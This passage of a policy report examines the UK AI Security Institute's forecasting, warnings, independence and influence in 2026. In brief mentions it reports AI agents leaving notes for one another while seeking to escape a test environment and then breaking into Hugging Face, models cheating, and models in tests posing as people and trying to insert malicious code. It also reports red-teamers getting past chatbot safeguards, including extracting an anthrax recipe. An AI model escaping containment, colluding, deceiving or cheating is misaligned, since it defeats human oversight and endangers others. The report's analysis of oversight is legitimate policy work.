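Later models improved faster than either of AISI's doubling times implied. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do 16-minute cyber tasks 80% of the time. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings, which would take 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Yet by May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks that were eight hours or longer, with the same token limit.

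This check is rough because it uses only six tasks and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend when it came out. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. But these doubts can't fully explain such a large miss.

A ministry using the 3.4-hour threshold might have had almost no warning. In February 2026, the leading models could do three-hour tasks by Lyptus Research's more generous measure, so they had not yet reached the threshold. In April, Mythos Preview completed the undefended 20-hour range, The Last Ones, in some of its runs. It had a far larger token budget, but a cautious ministry would still have wanted its response ready by then.

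AISI also wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the forecast may have been off by only a few months, but that is most of the time the ministry would have to prepare for an open-weight equivalent.

Panels of forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that regularly surveys AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In a tournament it ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

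Forecasts of what AI will do to a profession, as opposed to what models can do in tests, have sometimes predicted change too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. A health ministry that had closed the training places would have needed many years to replace the doctors it hadn't trained. The ministry should probably assume that a model will pass a cyber test sooner than its experts estimate, but it has no good reason to make the same adjustment to their estimates of when AI will replace hospital staff.

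### What a false alarm costs

A ministry that prepares early enough will sometimes prepare for events that never happen. By a simple rule that weather forecasters use, preparing is worthwhile if the probability of the event is higher than the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent. If replacing the hospitals' old software costs £30 million and would prevent £200 million of harm if the attacks come, the ministry should replace it at any probability of attack above 15%.

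If the probability of attacks is 20%, for instance, the ministry should go ahead even though the attacks will probably not come. If they don't, a newspaper could call the spending a waste, so the director should show the finance ministry this calculation before she spends the money. The threshold also depends on how well the response works. If new software would prevent only half the harm, the probability must be above 30% to justify the spending.

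The ministry can reduce the cost of a false alarm by dividing the preparation into stages, each with its own threshold. The thresholds below assume the 4.7-month doubling time, and the costs are invented.

| Stage | Cost | Time it takes | Start when models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the old software in every hospital | £1 million | 3 months | 3.4-hour tasks |
| Choose suppliers and sign contracts | £4 million | 4 months | 5.3-hour tasks |
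| Replace the software | £25 million | 5 months | 9.6-hour tasks |

If progress stalls at four hours, the ministry will have spent £1 million on a list that would still help it against ordinary criminals. The plan's weakness is that a single model can cross two thresholds at once. The jump from three hours to eight would do this, and the ministry would have to make the list and choose the suppliers at the same time.

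False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next warning. A unit can limit this loss of trust by giving a probability with each warning and publishing its track record. If it gives ten warnings at 20% and two come true, its estimates were accurate, but people who heard only "AI will soon attack hospitals" will count the other eight as mistakes.

Barnett objects to waiting for thresholds when the danger is large enough. He argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. He therefore wants them to keep their options open by acting now to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and require developers to report what their models can do. He claims these measures would cost relatively little today.

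Barnett's argument is persuasive for dangers that nobody can measure or undo, and AISI's experience supports his doubts about early signals. But the argument gives a government no way to decide how much to spend or when it has done enough, and it could justify almost any precaution. He also wants governments to track capabilities so that they know when to restrain AI, which requires some kind of threshold. A threshold is still useful for attacks on hospitals, because the ministry has a repeatable test and can estimate what its response would cost. Since AISI's trends have already proved too slow once, the ministry should make its £1 million list of old software now, without waiting for any model to reach 3.4 hours.

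## Getting findings used and judging whether the unit works

An early-warning threshold is useless if the official who must act on it never hears that a model has crossed it. Whittlestone and Clark warned of a measurement body with no link to policymakers, which would have this problem. Such a body could still look successful for years because it would publish regularly and journalists would quote it.

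British regulators had a similar problem in 2026. In March the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary group of four regulators, warned in a foresight paper that AI agents might secretly collude. In July OpenAI's agents left notes for one another while looking for a way out of their test environment, and then broke into Hugging Face. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* complained in August that no regulatory framework was on the horizon. The regulators had identified a real danger, although they had been thinking mainly of agents that trade in markets and so hardly predicted the attack. But new legislation would have required a minister to take up their warning.

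A unit can reduce this risk by addressing each finding to one official and asking for a written reply. If a new model finds eleven of the twenty planted flaws in our health ministry's test, the unit should send the result to the director responsible for hospital software, with a proposed action and a date. She may decide not to act, but she has to state that decision in her reply.

### Ways to deliver a finding

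| Channel | Who receives the finding | When it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | A minister or senior official | A decision is days away | Outsiders can't check what the unit said |
| Alert to a cyber or biosecurity agency | People who can repair systems or watch for attacks | The danger is specific | Secrecy limits who can prepare |
| Report to the developer | The company's safety staff | The company can still fix the model | The company decides whether to act |
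| Public trends report | Departments, MPs and the press | Officials are planning budgets | The figures may be out of date within months |
| Evidence to parliament | MPs | Ministers have been slow to act | Civil servants speak for their ministers |
| Open letter | Everybody | The warning concerns the whole government | Letters lose their force if the unit writes many |

AISI's reports to developers have the quickest visible results. The head of its red team says in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express, reprinted from The New York Times, May 2026) that his team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and told the company how. Companies then try to fix the problem and report back, he says. AISI also works with Britain's security agencies on emerging threats, but outsiders can see little of that work.

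### Publishing or keeping quiet

The same New York Times reporters watched AISI's staff coax a chatbot into giving a recipe for anthrax, and agreed not to name the chatbot. Withholding the name was sensible, since a criminal could have tried the same thing. But it also spared the company embarrassment, and readers couldn't tell which companies' products had the problem.

Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. A monitoring unit could adopt a similar rule. It would publish that safeguards had failed, name the model once the developer had fixed the flaw or the time had run out, and keep the method of bypassing the safeguards secret for as long as it remained dangerous. It should also publish the number of reports it is withholding, so that MPs know they exist.

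Speed also affects whether findings get used. AISI released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. If AISI had taken a month, many of those experts would probably have already formed their views from Anthropic's account.

### The letter of November 2026

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave their most prominent warning in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The four-page letter was dated 29 November. The next day, Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, made up of MPs who chair other Commons committees, and his office published it.

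The passages he read appear in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). In them, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement. They believed, also with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

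UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico story, reports that the letter also said signs of AI improving itself might appear only after the process had begun. If so, a threshold based on such signs would trigger too late, which supports Barnett's case for acting before anyone can measure the danger.

The warning became stronger as others repeated it. Burnham spoke of a "tipping point" and said that self-improving AI had come "a lot closer in recent months". Reuters, in the story The Straits Times carried, attributed the second phrase to the letter, but in the transcript Burnham says it himself between two quotations. Publishing the letter at once was useful because anyone could compare it with the speech.

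Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami, and he offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

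It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. On Friday 27 November, somebody attacked the Department for Work and Pensions' computers, apparently using AI. Burnham telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday, the day before the letter arrived. In Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he credits AISI, the companies and other leaders for his intervention. Tom Ough, a commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it took both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised".

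Burnham also admitted that he had needed persuading to give the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place in Cabinet. He now credited Narayan with greatly improving his colleagues' understanding, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Months of explanation inside government may therefore have mattered more than one four-page letter. The letter probably gave Burnham expert support for a position he was already moving towards. Providing such support is a proper use of a technical unit, but a letter he didn't want to receive would better test the unit's influence.

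### From a test to a decision

AISI's work on cyberattacks is among the most extensively documented. AISI cut its estimate of how long it takes for the length of cyber tasks AI can complete to double, from eight months to 4.7. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Burnham based his November warning on this research.

The transcript supports this only in part. The passages Burnham read out were about AI that builds AI. His figure on cyberattacks came from the National Cyber Security Centre, which had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He did order a review of every department's cyber defences, but he did so after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and he would probably have ordered it even if the doubling time had still been eight months. The Budget had already put £500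 million into testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's estimates may have influenced that sum, but the public documents don't show whether they did.

A unit can better document how its findings are used by keeping a decision log. For each finding, it records who received it, when, what they decided and what they would have done without it. The last item is easy to exaggerate, so an auditor should ask the officials directly. For our health ministry, a good entry would show that a director moved up the replacement of old software by a year because of a test result.

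### How goodwill can lead to capture

Regulatory capture means that a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it watches, which can happen without bribery. AISI needs unreleased models, which developers can refuse to provide. Without them, AISI would be less useful to ministers and less attractive to recruits. Its managers therefore have a reason to avoid offending developers, perhaps by softening a report or postponing an awkward test. Staff who move between AISI and the companies add to the risk.

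This dependence may already affect what the government says in public. In September 2026, after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI, an opposition leader raised the matter in Parliament. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safe. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with the industry, including Anthropic. Neither criticised the company in the replies quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. This could be because the government hoped to get the next model, or because it preferred to settle the dispute in private.

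The British state has other ties to the developers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objects to a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister taking a global lobbying role with Anthropic. The adviser intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency, and Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest". Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to plan research with ARIA, in which case the conflict would concern AISI too.

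AISI's results are weak evidence against capture by developers. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it has published the rates at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated. But developers usually want to hear about flaws they can fix, and a flaw that rivals share doesn't single out any one of them. Publishing a result against a developer's wishes would be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether AISI has done so.

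Using private evaluators would not solve the problem. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that one evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A government at least has other things a developer wants, such as contracts and planning permission for data centres, but a unit that relies on them is no longer a purely scientific body.

### How ministers can bend a unit

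Ministers can influence a unit without changing its results, because they choose its questions, appoint its head, decide when it may publish and set its budget. In 2023 the government asked AISI to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Fifteen months later Technology Secretary Peter Kyle removed bias and freedom of speech from its work. He argued in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that AISI's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be".

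Kyle had a point, because voters can remove a minister who chooses the wrong priorities but can't remove a scientist. A unit that joins arguments about free speech also makes enemies who may later close it. However, testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group is much less political than deciding what people may say. The narrower remit still left room for serious warnings, such as the November letter about losing control of AI.

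Ministers do more damage when they interfere with a unit's findings. The clearest example is the White House's decision to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments. No public evidence shows that British ministers have suppressed an AISI finding, but they have the means to do so, because AISI's staff are civil servants, who by convention give evidence to Parliament on behalf of their ministers. AISI shared a panel with senior government officials when it appeared before Byrne's committee on 13 October 2026, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

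### The Office of Technology Assessment

No president could silence the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), because it worked for the US Congress. Congress itself closed it in 1995.

Congress had created the OTA in 1972 to get technical advice that did not come from the president's agencies or lobbyists. By the 1990s the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of $22 million a year. That is roughly $47 million in today's money, more than four times CAISI's budget. In a little over 20 years it produced about 750 reports and papers, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

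A study usually began with a request from a congressional committee. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, decided whether to approve it. OTA staff then formed an advisory panel of experts and interested groups, hired contractors for parts of the work and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The staff set out several options and the likely consequences of each without recommending one, which helped both parties trust the work. A full study often took 18 months to two years.

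In 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising smaller government, and their leaders wanted to start with Congress's own budget. They argued that the OTA was slow and that other congressional agencies could do its work. Some Republicans had distrusted it since the 1980s, when its analysts doubted that President Reagan's missile defence programme would work. The election also replaced every committee chairman in the House, so the OTA lost many of its established customers at once. Amo Houghton, a Republican, tried to save it and failed. The savings from closing it were mainly symbolic, at about one dollar in every 70,000 of federal spending.

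Congress lost experienced staff and the network of experts they had built. It kept its research service and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which began its own technology assessments in 2002 and formed a larger science and technology team in 2019. It is hard to show how much worse Congress's decisions became in between. The OTA's supporters credited its review of one agency's computer plans with saving $368 million, nearly 17 years of the office's budget, but this assumes that nobody else would have spotted the problem. The loss is easier to see in 2026, when CAISI's assessments stopped and members of Congress had to ask the administration why. An office of their own might have given them a second assessment.

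The OTA's methods would be too slow for frontier AI. If the length of cyber tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold during a two-year study (2^(24/4.7)). The OTA's closure is still instructive, because Congress ended its funding without repealing the law behind it, even though the office had a bipartisan board and a good reputation. A statute for AISI or CAISI would therefore offer limited protection unless the unit also had several years' funding and users in every major party who would miss it.

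### Is AISI still fit for its purpose?

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, raised this question in October as calls for regulation grew louder. Few participants in the debate doubt AISI's competence. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, presents the institute as the watchdog that America's technology leaders say they want. Participants mostly disagree about whether a research body is enough.

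The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. For instance, the government has not defined which risks are acceptable, and nobody has the power to stop a dangerous release. The MPs note that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI thinks a model is unsafe and its developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to release it. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it.

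MPs and campaigners disagree about who should get the missing powers. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of a ban on superintelligence wants AISI to become the regulator, because it already has the experts. The committee prefers a separate regulator that could pause risky training and delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, using evidence from AISI.

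The committee's plan would keep AISI out of enforcement, but the regulator would also need engineers and would compete with AISI for them. AISI could run tests for the regulator, but developers would then treat it as part of the regulator. The law would need to specify which results AISI must pass on and which it may keep confidential.

Ministers have not accepted either plan. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan told Reuters in August that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if necessary. He did not want to obsess "only with the mechanism".

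Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access, partly because other public bodies and American non-profits now do similar work. They suggest researching how to verify developers' claims and how to identify and trace AI agents. They also want AISI to help write the standards that British testing firms must meet to work on critical infrastructure, while the national accreditation service certifies the firms. This would give AISI a role that no foreign government could take away. But if AISI also has to help British testing firms grow, it may be captured by that industry and become reluctant to criticise a firm's poor work.

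AISI seems fit for its job of finding out what models can do. Most complaints about it concern a different job, which Parliament has not given to anyone.

### A scorecard

A parliament or auditor can use the questions below to judge whether a unit's findings are used, what access it has and how independent it is. The number of reports is a poor measure, because a unit disconnected from decision-makers can still produce many.

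| Question | Evidence that would answer it | AISI at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does each project have a named user? | A list of projects, with the official and the decision each one serves | Partly. The Prime Minister uses its advice, but there is no public list |
| Have findings changed decisions? | A decision log, checked in interviews with the officials | Yes for developers, who have fixed flaws. Unclear for ministers |
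| Do findings arrive in time? | The dates of each model's release, test, report and decision | Mixed. Six days for Mythos Preview, but almost three months from GPT-6 Astra's release to the Zero Energy results |
| Does the unit see the models it needs? | A log of models requested, received and refused | Usually, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch |
| Are its results reliable? | Outside teams' attempts to repeat tests, and a record of past forecasts | Good on published tests, which give the number of runs. Its forecasts of progress have been too slow |
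| Does it publish unwelcome results? | Drafts, and the changes that companies and ministers requested | It has published developers' failures. Nobody outside can see the drafts |
| Could it survive a hostile minister? | Its legal basis, length of funding and support across parties | It has survived a change of government, but no law protects it |
| Does it run its own tests safely? | Incident reports and an outside security review | Not always. Models in its tests posed as people and tried to put malicious code into real software, as GlobalCapital reported |

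AISI presumably already holds much of the missing evidence, such as the drafts and its correspondence about access. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, could read these papers in confidence and publish its conclusions without revealing companies' secrets. A new unit should start its access log and decision log on its first day, because officials can't reliably remember a year later why they made a decision.
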